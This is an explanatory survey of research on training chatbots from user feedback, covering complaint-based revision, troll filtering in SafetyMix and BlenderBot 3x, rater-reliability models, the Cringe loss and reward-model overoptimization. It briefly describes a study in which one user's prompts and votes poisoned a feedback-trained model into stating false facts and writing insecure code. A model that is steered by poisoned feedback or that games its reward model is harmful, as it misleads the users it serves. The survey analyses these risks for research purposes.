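Chatbot users also give feedback in their messages, for example by writing "no, I meant the other one". Such remarks are much more common than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Most of it was negative, with users repeating a request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something that was missing.

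Liu and colleagues tested whether these complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements for each reply that had drawn a complaint. It wrote the first from the user's original message alone, and the second from that message, the old reply and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, it preferred the second replacement only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. Without the complaint, the figures fell to 19% and 9%.

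Liu and colleagues next fine-tuned two small models on each kind of replacement reply, and GPT-4 scored the results on two sets of questions. On MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, training on replies that used the complaints beat training on new replies to randomly chosen messages in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, it did worse in all four, with the largest drop from 56.2 to 31.8. They suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may become worse at following clear instructions. They also tried training on only whether feedback was positive or negative, which is closer to using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and got mixed results.

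Some of the noise came from the users. Liu and colleagues found people praising a chatbot for giving in to requests it should have refused, which resembles the weak thumbs-ups in BlenderBot's adversarial conversations. The researchers also added noise by using GPT-4o-mini to find feedback automatically. In the conversations they had labeled by hand, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it picked out contained no feedback.

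Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful but that the usual way of scoring replies hides its value. They put deliberate mistakes into good answers, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential step. A model then revised each answer with a simulated user complaint and, separately, without one. Because the researchers knew what each mistake was, another model could check whether the revision had fixed it. When the complaint explained the solution, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the mistakes, compared with 86.3% without a complaint. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 80.8%, compared with 49.2%.

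They repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. When the model was given the complaint, the share of revisions that dealt with it rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had succeeded, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reply was better. For the larger model's revisions, it chose the successful one 34% of the time. It often favoured a reply with better style that still had the original problem.

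In both papers, automatic judges often prefer replies written without using the user's complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute what Liu and colleagues' result means, and attribute it to errors by the judge. Their experiment with planted mistakes is good evidence that such judges can miss a real correction.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and didn't train a model on the feedback, so their findings don't overturn the earlier training results. A complaint may well help to fix the reply it refers to, even if training on thousands of complaints makes a model worse at answering other people's questions. A bias in GPT-4's scoring could explain part of the fall on WildBench, but on MT-Bench GPT-4 mostly gave higher scores to the models trained with complaints. Settling the matter would take a training experiment with human judges, or with questions whose answers can be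 checked.

Real complaints also provide weaker evidence than planted mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as someone asking for a pasta recipe and later adding that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that raw feedback is noisy. When people checked the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had dealt with the complaint, agreement beyond chance was high for the planted mistakes (0.81, where 1 is perfect) but only 0.24 for the real complaints.

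The closest equivalent to a thumbs-down in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments was their weakest form of feedback, in which simulated users said only that an answer was wrong. This feedback raised the share of mistakes fixed by about three percentage points for the larger model and ten for the smaller one. The simulated users were always right that an answer was wrong, but crowdworkers disagreed with about half of the thumbs-downs on BlenderBot's replies.

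## Separating helpful users from trolls

Rude visitors often gave honest ratings, so Meta could not clean its data just by discarding adversarial conversations. Ju and colleagues had already worked on this problem in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, published the day BlenderBot 3 went online. They divide users into helpers, whose messages and labels are mostly sincere, and trolls, who supply toxic messages or false labels. Their main proposal is to decide whether to trust an example partly by what else the same person has sent.

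### A benchmark with simulated trolls

Nobody knows for certain which visitors to a public website are trolls, so it is hard to measure how well a filter finds them. Ju and colleagues therefore built SafetyMix, a benchmark that assigns real messages to simulated users. The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers wrote for earlier safety research. Half are standard and half are adversarial, meaning that researchers had asked the crowdworkers for difficult messages. About 10% of the pool is unsafe, and every message has a label that the researchers treat as correct.

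Each simulated user gets about ten messages. The benchmark leaves a helper's labels alone and corrupts a troll's labels in one of six ways, which Ju and colleagues define as follows:

| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Standard, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | A set share reversed |
| Master troll | Adversarial, safe and unsafe | A set share reversed |
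| Lazy troll | Standard, safe and unsafe | A set share random |
| Safe troll | Standard and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Standard and adversarial, safe and unsafe | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Adversarial, unsafe only | Always "safe" |

Not all of these trolls are malicious. A lazy troll could be someone who clicks without reading. The types also differ in how often they are wrong. If their messages have the same mix of safe and unsafe content as the pool, about 90% of a safe troll's labels are correct, compared with about 10% of an unsafe troll's.

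The training set has only 200 messages, half from about ten helpers and half from about ten trolls. The researchers train a classifier on these messages to tell safe ones from unsafe ones, then test it on correctly labeled messages. This task is simpler than the one Meta faced on its website, where visitors rated messages the bot had written and could switch between being sincere and joking. A SafetyMix user supplies both the message and its label, and behaves the same way throughout.

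### How the filters work

Most of the filters start with cross-validation. Ju and colleagues split the training set into three parts, train a classifier on two of them and use it to predict the labels in the third. They do this once for each part, so every message gets a prediction from a classifier that has not trained on it and so cannot have memorized a false label. An example gets a high trust score if the prediction agrees with the user's label and a low score if it strongly disagrees.

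Researchers can train the classifier without knowing which labels are false. Suppose users have labeled most insults as unsafe and a few as safe. A classifier trained on these labels will probably learn that insults are unsafe, so its predictions will conflict with the few "safe" labels. The method depends on the correct labels forming a clearer pattern than the false ones.

The simplest filter removes examples with low trust scores. Another keeps them but reverses their labels, which does more harm than removal when the user's label was correct. A third approach, bootstrapping, has no separate filtering step. During training, it replaces each label with a blend of that label and the model's current prediction, so labels to which the model assigns low probability have less influence.

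These methods all assess messages individually, while user-based filtering also considers the sender's record. Its basic form combines the trust scores of all of a user's examples and removes all of that user's examples if the result is too low. A stricter version also removes low-scoring examples from the remaining users.

The last method is softer. It scores each message x as

αf(x) + (1 − α)g(other messages by the same user)

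where f(x) is the message's own trust score, g is the average score of the user's other messages, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them. Take α = 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.5, and suppose a doubtful message scores 0.45. If the user's other messages average 0.9, the combined score is 0.675 and the message stays. If they average 0.2, the combined score is 0.325 and the message goes. The user's record decides the doubtful cases, but a very implausible label can still fail despite a good record.

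A later remark by Ju and colleagues about setting α to 0 fits the description in Meta AI's technical report but not the formula above. In the report, the score is the message's own score plus α times the sum of the user's other scores, so α = 0 leaves only the message's own score. In the formula above, α = 0 would mean ignoring the message itself and looking only at the user's other messages. The two versions also treat users who send many messages differently, because a sum grows with the number of messages and an average doesn't.

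In SafetyMix, the validation set contains troll labels, as the training set does. Researchers use the validation set to decide when to stop training, so Ju and colleagues clean it too. They train a classifier on the cleaned training set, use it to clean the validation set, and then train the final classifier with both.

### How much the filters helped

These are the error rates on SafetyMix with standard trolls, as Meta AI summarizes them:

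| Method | No trolls | Half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 31% |
| Bootstrapping | 4% | 24% |
| Reversing doubtful labels | 6% | 23% |
| Removing doubtful examples | 5% | 19% |
| Removing untrustworthy users | 6% | 23% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% |
| Removing untrustworthy users and doubtful examples | 5% | 12% |
| Removing exactly the trolls | 4% | 8% |

No real filter could be expected to beat the last row, because it uses the simulation's own record of who the trolls are. Its error rate is still 8% rather than 4%, probably because only half of the 200 messages remain for training. Trolls raise the error rate 23 points above that 8%. Removing doubtful examples lowers it by 12 points, and removing both users and examples lowers it by 19.

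Removing whole users did worse on its own than removing single examples, with an error rate of 23% compared with 19%. With about 20 users in the training set, each mistake matters a lot. Removing one helper loses about ten correct labels, and missing one troll leaves all of that troll's false labels in place. The combined method can catch some of those false labels in its second check. The soft score avoids the problem because it doesn't apply a single decision to everything a user sent.

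When there are no trolls, filtering can slightly raise the error rate. It rises from 4% to 5% with the combined method and to 6% with user removal alone, because both discard some sincere examples. With the soft score, the rounded error rate stays at 4%. A team that expects few trolls might reasonably prefer the soft score, even though the combined method does better when half of the users are trolls.

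### Trolls that the filters could not find

None of the filters beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls, who send only subtle unsafe messages and label them all safe. Cross-validation can expose a false label only if the training set has correctly labeled examples of the same kind of message. The helpers send standard messages, so every subtle unsafe message in the training set comes from a troll and is labeled safe. A classifier trained on some of these trolls' messages will predict the same false label for the rest of their messages, which then get high trust scores.

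Checking a user's other messages can't fix this, because a gaslight troll's other messages look just as trustworthy. The filter may remove some helpers' messages and keep the trolls'. Catching these trolls requires information from outside the users' data, such as an existing safety classifier or a sample checked by paid workers. Meta had both. Besides training the reward model, the crowdworkers' labels on real conversations could therefore expose false labels that looked normal within the users' own data.

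### A small test on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tested the methods on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. User-based methods again identified bad messages better than methods that treated each message separately. These people had not been assigned a type, so the result suggests that bad behaviour also clusters by person outside the simulation.

The sample is small, with six or seven messages per conversation. It also can't include visitors who arrived after the news stories, because the study appeared on launch day. The conversations most likely came from the earlier advertising trial. The test supports the general idea of using a person's record, but it is too small to choose between methods with similar results or to set a cut-off for the public site.

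### What Meta used for BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used user-based filtering in two places, starting with the reward model. They ran cross-validation on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and measured how often each user disagreed with the model's predictions. If the share of disagreements was above a threshold, they removed all of that user's ratings. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0% when users' ratings were its only training data.

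The gain is at most about 24 messages in the test set, so some of it may be luck. It is far smaller than the improvements on SafetyMix, partly because there were probably fewer false ratings from trolls to remove. In the larger collection, the thumbs-downs from adversarial conversations were about as reliable as the others. The disagreements between users and crowdworkers came mostly from ordinary users, so filtering out bad users could not do much about them. Before the launch, Meta AI had raised the possibility that adversarial users caused these disagreements and that filtering out those users would give much better statistics.

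The method was also the simple removal of whole users, the weakest of the three user-based methods against SafetyMix's standard trolls. Avoiding the combined method may be reasonable here, because the reward model is right only about 80% of the time. Removing every rating that conflicts with its predictions would also remove many of the ratings that could correct it.

Most people also rated so few messages that their record is not much better evidence of whether they are sincere than a single rating. Conversations with any ratings had two or three on average, compared with ten labeled messages per user in SafetyMix. As a hypothetical example, suppose that sincere users disagree with the model 30% of the time, and that the filter removes anyone who disagrees with it on more than half of their ratings. If the disagreements are independent, the filter will wrongly remove 22% of sincere users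 with three ratings but only 5% of those with ten.

It isn't clear that this filter affected the finished chatbot. Xu and colleagues don't describe the user ratings behind their main reward model as filtered, though they do for two other versions.

The second use came later, when Xu and colleagues trained the 175B model. They used the reward model and an updated safety classifier to sort messages from the public trial into good and bad examples. They then discarded the good examples from any user who had produced unsafe messages, but kept the bad ones. Offensive messages that the classifiers missed are most likely to be in conversations with users who were already sending abuse, and the model would learn to imitate any that were labelled good. Bad examples from the same conversations carry less risk, because the model learns to avoid them.

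This rule is cruder than any method in the SafetyMix comparison. It doesn't average over the user's messages, so a single unsafe message may have been enough to exclude all of a person's good examples. Xu and colleagues didn't train a 175B version without the rule, so its contribution to the final model's quality or safety is unknown.

### What filtering loses

The rule must have removed many good replies. By the crowdworkers' judgements, about 77% of the bot's messages in adversarial conversations were good, which would be about 617,000 messages, or 27% of all its good messages. This is only a rough guide to how many the rule removed, because the users who sent something unsafe are not exactly the people in the adversarial conversations.

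Meta had millions of messages to train on, so losing that many was a smaller problem than losing good replies to rude users. A calm, sensible reply to an insult is one of the most useful things a chatbot could learn from a public trial, and such replies came mainly from hostile conversations. After the filtering, those conversations supplied mostly examples of what not to say.

Filtering the ratings risks removing helpful users, who can have good reasons to disagree with a model trained on everyone else's ratings. Someone with specialist knowledge may notice errors that others miss, and people with uncommon political or religious views may sincerely object to replies that most visitors like. A filter that measures disagreement can't distinguish these users from trolls. Removing either group makes the remaining ratings more consistent, so greater consistency doesn't prove that the filter removed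 the right people.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* how much can depend on such choices. When they removed annotators with highly inconsistent answers from data used to train language models, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many of the removed answers were not real preferences, and that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. If so, leaving those answers in also distorts the result. But because the filter changes nearly one verdict in five, someone should check what kinds of people and opinions it removes.

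### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Projects that pay for labels have an easier task, because they can ask several people about the same message. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight workers label each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Agreement in the first two batches was lower than expected, and the researchers found that several workers who had labeled many posts weren't reading them. All had met the usual entry requirements, including an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier tasks. The researchers removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than a quarter of the time, and had the affected posts labeled again.

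This check has a weakness similar to the problem of SafetyMix's safe troll. Most posts belonged in the "neither" category, so a worker who always chose it would have agreed with the majority most of the time. BlenderBot's users are even harder to check because each was usually the only one to rate a given reply, so Meta had to compare their ratings with a model's predictions rather than with other people's ratings.

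Newer methods estimate the quality of the answers and the reliability of the raters together. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, work with data in which people choose the better of two items. They give each item a reward r and each worker s a reliability β between −1 and 1. The probability that the worker prefers item w to item l is

σ(βₛ(r_w − r_l))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the better item's reward is 2 points higher, an ideal worker (β = 1) chooses it 88% of the time. A worker who clicks at random (β = 0) chooses it 50% of the time, and one who deliberately gives wrong answers (β = −1) only 12% of the time.

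The algorithm estimates the items' rewards from the current reliabilities, giving more weight to reliable workers, then re-estimates the reliabilities from the new rewards, and repeats. A consistently contrary worker ends up with a negative β, so the algorithm can use that person's choices in reverse instead of losing the information by removing them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, with a trust value for each source of feedback that can be positive, near zero or negative.

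Shejole and colleagues tested their method on about 250,000 comparisons in which workers had judged which of two faces was older. On the original data, it was barely more accurate than a standard method that weights all workers equally (79.2% against 79.0%), perhaps because the data's creators had already removed workers who failed easy check questions. After the researchers added simulated spammers, methods that estimate workers' reliability remained accurate even when spammers made up 44% of all workers, while methods that don't estimate it became much less accurate.

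The workers in the original data had made about 61 comparisons each. Shejole and colleagues ran a simulation that spread 25,000 comparisons over 500 to 8,000 workers. As the number of comparisons per worker fell from 50 to about three, every method got worse. In other simulations without hostile workers, estimating reliability made results slightly worse when data were scarce. BlenderBot's visitors, with two or three ratings per conversation, were at the unfavourable end of the range in the first simulation.

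Ratings alone, however many are collected, can't show whether most people are honest and a few are contrary, or the reverse. This is because the formula gives exactly the same probabilities if every reward and every reliability changes sign. Choosing between the two requires an outside assumption, usually that most raters mean well. That assumption is fair for most services, but it fails for the subtle unsafe messages in SafetyMix's gaslight test.

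Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users answers from two models, one known to be stronger, without revealing which is which. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often than chance, while careless users will choose each about equally. If attentive users would choose the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who pays attention only a fifth of the time would choose it about 55% of the time. Each comparison then works partly as a check question, without anyone having written a correct answer.

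They tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, and kept the 80% who appeared most attentive. A model trained on the filtered choices beat its original version in 64% to 73% of comparisons across four settings, compared with 58% to 67% for a model trained on all the choices. The benefit disappeared when both answers came from the same model, because careless users then looked the same as attentive ones. Filtering too strictly also hurt performance because it left too little data, and the best cut-off depended on how many users were careless. Real users may be harder to sort because the method assumes that attentive people all prefer the stronger model equally often, so someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style would look careless.

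A training method can also give unreliable users' ratings less weight instead of removing those users. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator and uses the scores to control how strongly each example changes the model. This requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Of the study's two public datasets, MultiPref includes anonymous annotator identifiers, but HelpSteer2 doesn't, so the researchers had to use each rating's position in the list as a rough substitute. A company that removes all user identifiers to protect privacy also prevents anyone who receives the data from filtering it by user.

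All of these methods look for people who are often wrong, so they may miss someone who wants to change a model in one particular way. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user who could only write prompts and vote on answers could change how a feedback-trained model behaved for everyone. The changes included false facts, invented financial news and a tendency to write less secure code. SafetyMix, where half the users are trolls with mostly general bad habits, doesn't test for this threat. Protecting against it would require limiting each person's influence on the model and checking the retrained model before its release.

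### When sincere users give misleading feedback

Even without trolls, some well-meaning users would still give misleading feedback. *WildReward* (2026), a study of reward models trained on users' reactions, notes that people often respond negatively when a chatbot correctly refuses a sensitive request. Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026) shows that politeness causes the opposite error, positive reactions to bad answers, in experiments with small language models that learn from their users every night.

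In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters worked as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop, handling 30 requests a day. A second model judged each attempt by the simulated customer's reaction, without seeing the result. At night, the assistant trained on the attempts judged successful. Kongsilp measured its progress with 50 separate shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100. The assistant started at about 13, and when it trained on attempts that had truly succeeded, it reached about 62 within two weeks.

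One version of the reaction reader classified polite thanks as success. A customer who had got nothing might thank the assistant for trying and leave, and the failed attempt would become a training example. Three of five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, then collapsed and ended at 3 or below. The other two reached 55 and 57. Nothing in these customers' behaviour would have marked them as trolls.

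Kongsilp then built a stricter reader, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. It also missed more real approval, accepting 59% of plain positive reactions instead of 70%. After two weeks, four of five runs were between 53 and 60, and the fifth had collapsed after learning from a single failure on its first night.

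The four successful runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. The strict reader accepted only about two examples a day, while the runs that used true outcomes had 20 or 21. This looks like the trade-off between clean data and enough data that Cai and Li found, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open because runs in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer examples. A run with true outcomes limited to two examples a day would help identify the cause.

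BlenderBot 3x was much less exposed to this kind of collapse. Its training data came in one large batch that the reward model had checked, so one or two bad examples could not dominate an update. Kongsilp's customers were also simulated, and the assistant mostly learned to complete a purchase. Kongsilp's results point to a risk for small models that learn from a handful of reactions at a time.

Another of Kongsilp's experiments, which applies more widely, used a customer-service test in which customers couldn't see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. They thanked it sincerely, and the strict reader correctly identified them as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. The share of test tasks solved by the larger of two models (1.7 billion parameters) fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true successes also lowered the score,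 to 13%, so bad examples were not the only problem. A filter based on users' honesty could not have removed the failed conversations, because the users were honest and didn't know anything had gone wrong.

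## Retraining a small model on the conversations

The reward model could label millions of the bot's messages as good or bad, and Meta next had to train a chatbot on them. A language model can learn to imitate good replies, but bad replies are harder to use because they show what to avoid without showing what the model should have written. To learn from bad replies, Xu and colleagues used the Cringe loss, a training method from *The Cringe Loss* (2022) by Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Meta. Meta first used the 3B model to test several ways of learning from the conversations.

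### How the Cringe loss works

A loss is a number that is high when a model's output is far from what its developers want. Training works by lowering it.

For good replies, the Cringe method uses the ordinary loss for language models. At each position in a reply, the model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the token that comes next in the good reply. The loss is 2.30 when p is 0.1 and 0.69 when p is 0.5, so lowering it makes the good reply more likely.

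The obvious approach to a bad reply is to make each of its tokens less likely. An older method, unlikelihood training, does this, but it has no control over which tokens become more likely instead. Probabilities must add up to 1, so some of what the bad token loses may go to rare or senseless tokens. The Cringe loss avoids this by choosing a specific alternative for each token of the bad reply:

1. Take the model's highest-scoring tokens at that position, leaving out the bad one. Adolphs and colleagues used the top five.
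2. Pick one of them at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked.
3. Calculate log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), where s⁻ is the score of the bad token and s⁺ is the score of the alternative.

Suppose the bad token has a score of 2 and the alternative a score of 1. The loss is log(1 + e¹), or 1.31. Training lowers the first score and raises the second. If they reach 0 and 2, the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. The gradient on the scores is then about a sixth as large, so the model changes little once it scores the alternative well above the bad token.

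The full objective adds the two losses:

total loss = loss on good replies + α × loss on bad replies

The weight α sets how much the bad replies count. Adolphs and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5. They found that removing one fault, such as contradictions, could make ordinary conversation slightly worse, and that α gives some control over this trade-off.

The method is imprecise because a label covers a whole reply but the loss applies to each token. If the bot says "Paris is the capital of Italy", only the last word is wrong, but training also discourages the others in that context. Good replies that contain the same words partly offset this. The alternative also comes from the model, so training might replace "Italy" with "Spain" instead of "France". Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the model must already be good enough to suggest reasonable alternatives. They also assumed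 that nobody had given false labels on purpose, which Meta couldn't assume about visitors to a public website.

### Training in rounds

A retrained model makes different mistakes from the old one, and the original data contain few examples of them. The Cringe method can therefore run in rounds. After the first round, the new model generates replies to the prompts in the training data. A classifier labels these replies good or bad, and the researchers add them to the data and train again. For BlenderBot, the reward model was the classifier, so a second round needed no new ratings from people.

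Adolphs and colleagues had found that the benefit of a second round of training depended on the task. When they gave a small chatbot toxic prompts, 59.4% of its replies were safe before training, 94.5% after one round and 99.9% after two. A test closer to BlenderBot's situation used about 22,000 conversations in which people had labeled each of a chatbot's replies. The first round raised average word-overlap F1 from 14.9 to 17.8, but the second left it unchanged. On topics that weren't in the training data, the second round lowered the score from 18.4 to 17.8, perhaps because the model had begun to overfit.

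Another reason to expect a second round to help the 3B model was that the model would be learning from its own mistakes. The public had talked to the 175B version, so most of the replies in the first round presumably came from a model nearly 60 times larger.

### Nine versions compared

Xu and colleagues compared the original 3B model with eight retrained versions. All eight used the original training data plus some public dialogue datasets, and seven also used messages from the public trial. The researchers scored each version in two ways.

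The first score came from the reward model, which judged each version's replies to prompts from the trial. The second was word-overlap F1, which compared each version's replies with reference replies that members of the research lab wrote for a sample of the conversations. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two replies. Two 12-word replies with two words in common would score 16.7 out of 100, close to the original model's average.

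| Data added to the original training | Reward-model score | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets only | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All human messages | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All bot messages | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Bot messages with users' own ratings | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Good and bad bot messages, labeled by a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
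| Good bot messages only, chosen by the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Good and bad bot messages, labeled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with two rounds of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

(The paper's text gives the last reward-model score as 90.4%. This is the score in the row above, so it is probably a slip.)

Adding the conversations to the training data helped little. Training on the human messages made the model worse on both measures. Crowdworkers judged about a third of these messages bad, and even good ones may be poor examples for a chatbot that mostly responds to what people say. Xu and colleagues note that training on players' lines had brought large gains in LIGHT, where people and the model both played characters.

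Training the small model on all the bot's messages raised its scores only slightly. About one in six messages was bad, and the model learned to imitate those too. The slight gain is still a little surprising if most of the messages came from the much larger model, since small models often improve by imitating bigger ones.

Training directly on users' ratings raised the reward-model score by 1.8 points but lowered F1 to 15.22, the lowest of any version. The unreliable thumbs-downs may partly explain the drop in F1, because the Cringe loss would have taught the model to avoid many good replies.

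The same ratings were much more useful when Meta first trained a reward model on them and then used its labels to retrain the small model. The reward-model score rose to 89.5% and F1 to 16.78. This was probably because the reward model could label messages that nobody had rated, extending 94,428 ratings to as many as 2.8 million messages, and because it could correct some of the users' mistakes. The experiment changed both the amount of data and the quality of the labels, so it can't show which mattered more. Training on only the rated messages, but with the reward model's labels, would have separated the two effects.

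Crowdworkers' labels improved the results further, but it is unclear by how much. The version that relied only on users' ratings gained 6.2 points on the reward-model score, compared with 7.1 points for the version that used the main reward model. On F1, it gained only about a quarter as much as that version.

The two measures differ even more on the effect of the bad examples. Adding them to the good ones raised the reward-model score by a negligible 0.1 points but raised F1 by 0.84. The bad examples produced most of the first round's F1 improvement over the original model, but judging by the reward-model score alone, Meta could have skipped the Cringe loss and just imitated the good replies.

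The paper reports only one result for each version and gives no margin of error, which makes it harder to choose between these readings. Xu and colleagues also adjusted the weights of the different datasets and of the Cringe loss where they could, but they didn't have enough computing power to try every combination, so some versions may have done better partly because their settings happened to suit them. The F1 differences are also small. For 12-word replies, the whole rise from 16.52 to 17.76 amounts to one more shared word in about every seven replies.

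### When the reward model is also the judge

The reward-model score has a more basic problem: Meta used the main reward model to choose the training examples for the most successful versions, and apparently also to score the results. If that model wrongly scored cheerful replies higher, for example, training would make the chatbot more cheerful and raise its score, whether or not people liked the replies better.

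When Xu and colleagues later trained the 175B model, they noticed that the reward model missed some replies with repeated phrases or poor punctuation, and they added simple rules to catch them. A 3B version with these faults could still have received a high score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this kind of error can go. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one. The gold score rose, then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

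When the language model generated n replies and the smaller reward model picked the best, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and this α is unrelated to the weight in the Cringe loss. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the selection changes the distribution of replies. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the improvement is gone at twice that distance.

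A rough calculation suggests that the first round of training changed BlenderBot only a little. If the reward model accepted 83% of the bot's messages, the share that crowdworkers judged good, then imitating only those would give a KL divergence of log(1/0.83), or about 0.19. Picking the better of two replies also gives about 0.19. Gao and colleagues picked the best of up to 60,000, which gives about 10. But the Cringe loss and the second round must have changed the model further, and Xu and colleagues don't report by how much.

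How far it is safe to go also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated this kind of experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may do harm. By this rule, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would allow about 25% more divergence but only 12% more improvement. BlenderBot's reward model learned from separate good and bad labels, so these figures don't carry over exactly. They do suggest that collecting more ratings is a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimize against.

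### What the F1 score adds

Word-overlap F1 doesn't use the reward model, so it is an independent check. All four versions trained with reward-model labels had a higher F1 than the original model, and the two-round version scored highest on both measures. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be only a result of training the model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Xu and colleagues also plotted the two measures against each other for many versions of the model and found that they generally rose together. For the nine versions in the table, the correlation is 0.80. It drops to 0.53 without the versions that have the highest and lowest reward-model scores. One of the versions that Meta later trained for safety scored 87.7% and 15.59, better than the original model on one measure and worse on the other.

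Even a strong correlation would leave the size of the improvement uncertain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true and estimated quality also rose together at first, but the estimate rose faster. The BlenderBot results could fit this pattern. The first round raised the reward-model score by 7.1 points and F1 by 0.96, while the second raised them by 4.1 and 0.28. For each point of F1, the reward-model score rose about twice as much in the second round as in the first, although with differences this small, that could also be due to chance.

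F1 is a weak measure of conversation. If a user mentions a trip to Spain, "Which cities will you visit?" and "That sounds lovely, I hope the weather is good" are both reasonable replies, but they share no words. A version of the model could also raise its score by learning the typical phrasing of the people who wrote the reference replies.

The version that relied only on users' ratings is another partial check, because a different reward model labeled its training data. It still scored 89.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on using the same model to label the data and score the results. But the main reward model had also learned from users' ratings, so the two models may share some mistakes.

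Adolphs and colleagues had faced the same difficulty in their test with toxic prompts, where one classifier both labeled the training replies and judged the final ones. They repeated the evaluation with an outside service, Perspective API, which rated 97.5% of replies safe after one round and 99.9% after two. This is a better check than word overlap because it measures the same quality in a different way. The equivalent for general conversation would be people's judgements, which Xu and colleagues collected for the 175B model but not for the 3B versions. The lessons about bad examples and users' raw ratings therefore rest on the two automatic scores.

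### From single labels to comparisons

The Cringe loss was designed for replies labeled good or bad individually, as with BlenderBot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. By 2023, most developers were instead training on comparisons, in which someone sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Unlike individual labels, a comparison can show which of two acceptable replies is better.

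Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the method to such pairs. (Jing Xu was the first author of both this paper and the BlenderBot 3x paper.) Their version multiplies the original loss by a gate:

σ((b − M)/τ)

The margin M is the log-probability of the better reply minus that of the worse one, σ is the logistic function, b sets where the gate closes, and τ sets how sharply it closes. With b = 0 and τ = 1, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 gets 88% of the full loss, while a pair it ranks correctly by a margin of 3 gets about 5%. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or separates by only a small margin.

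They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters and had a language model compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training method | Win rate, one round | Win rate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original Cringe loss | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe loss | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The model trained with the original loss did worst, although it learned from the same comparisons, converted into good and bad labels. A second round of training improved the results for all three methods.

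DPO, the closest competitor to the Cringe loss, became much more widely used. It trains the model so that the better reply's probability, relative to a reference copy of the model, increases more than the worse reply's. Its formula has the same basic shape as the Cringe loss, log(1 + exp(bad − good)), but it compares whole replies instead of single tokens, so it doesn't need to find an alternative for each token.

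BlenderBot's users saw only one reply at a time, so their ratings don't form pairs. In their second round, Xu, Lee and colleagues created pairs by scoring several new replies to the same message with a reward model and keeping the best and the worst.

### Training on fresh replies

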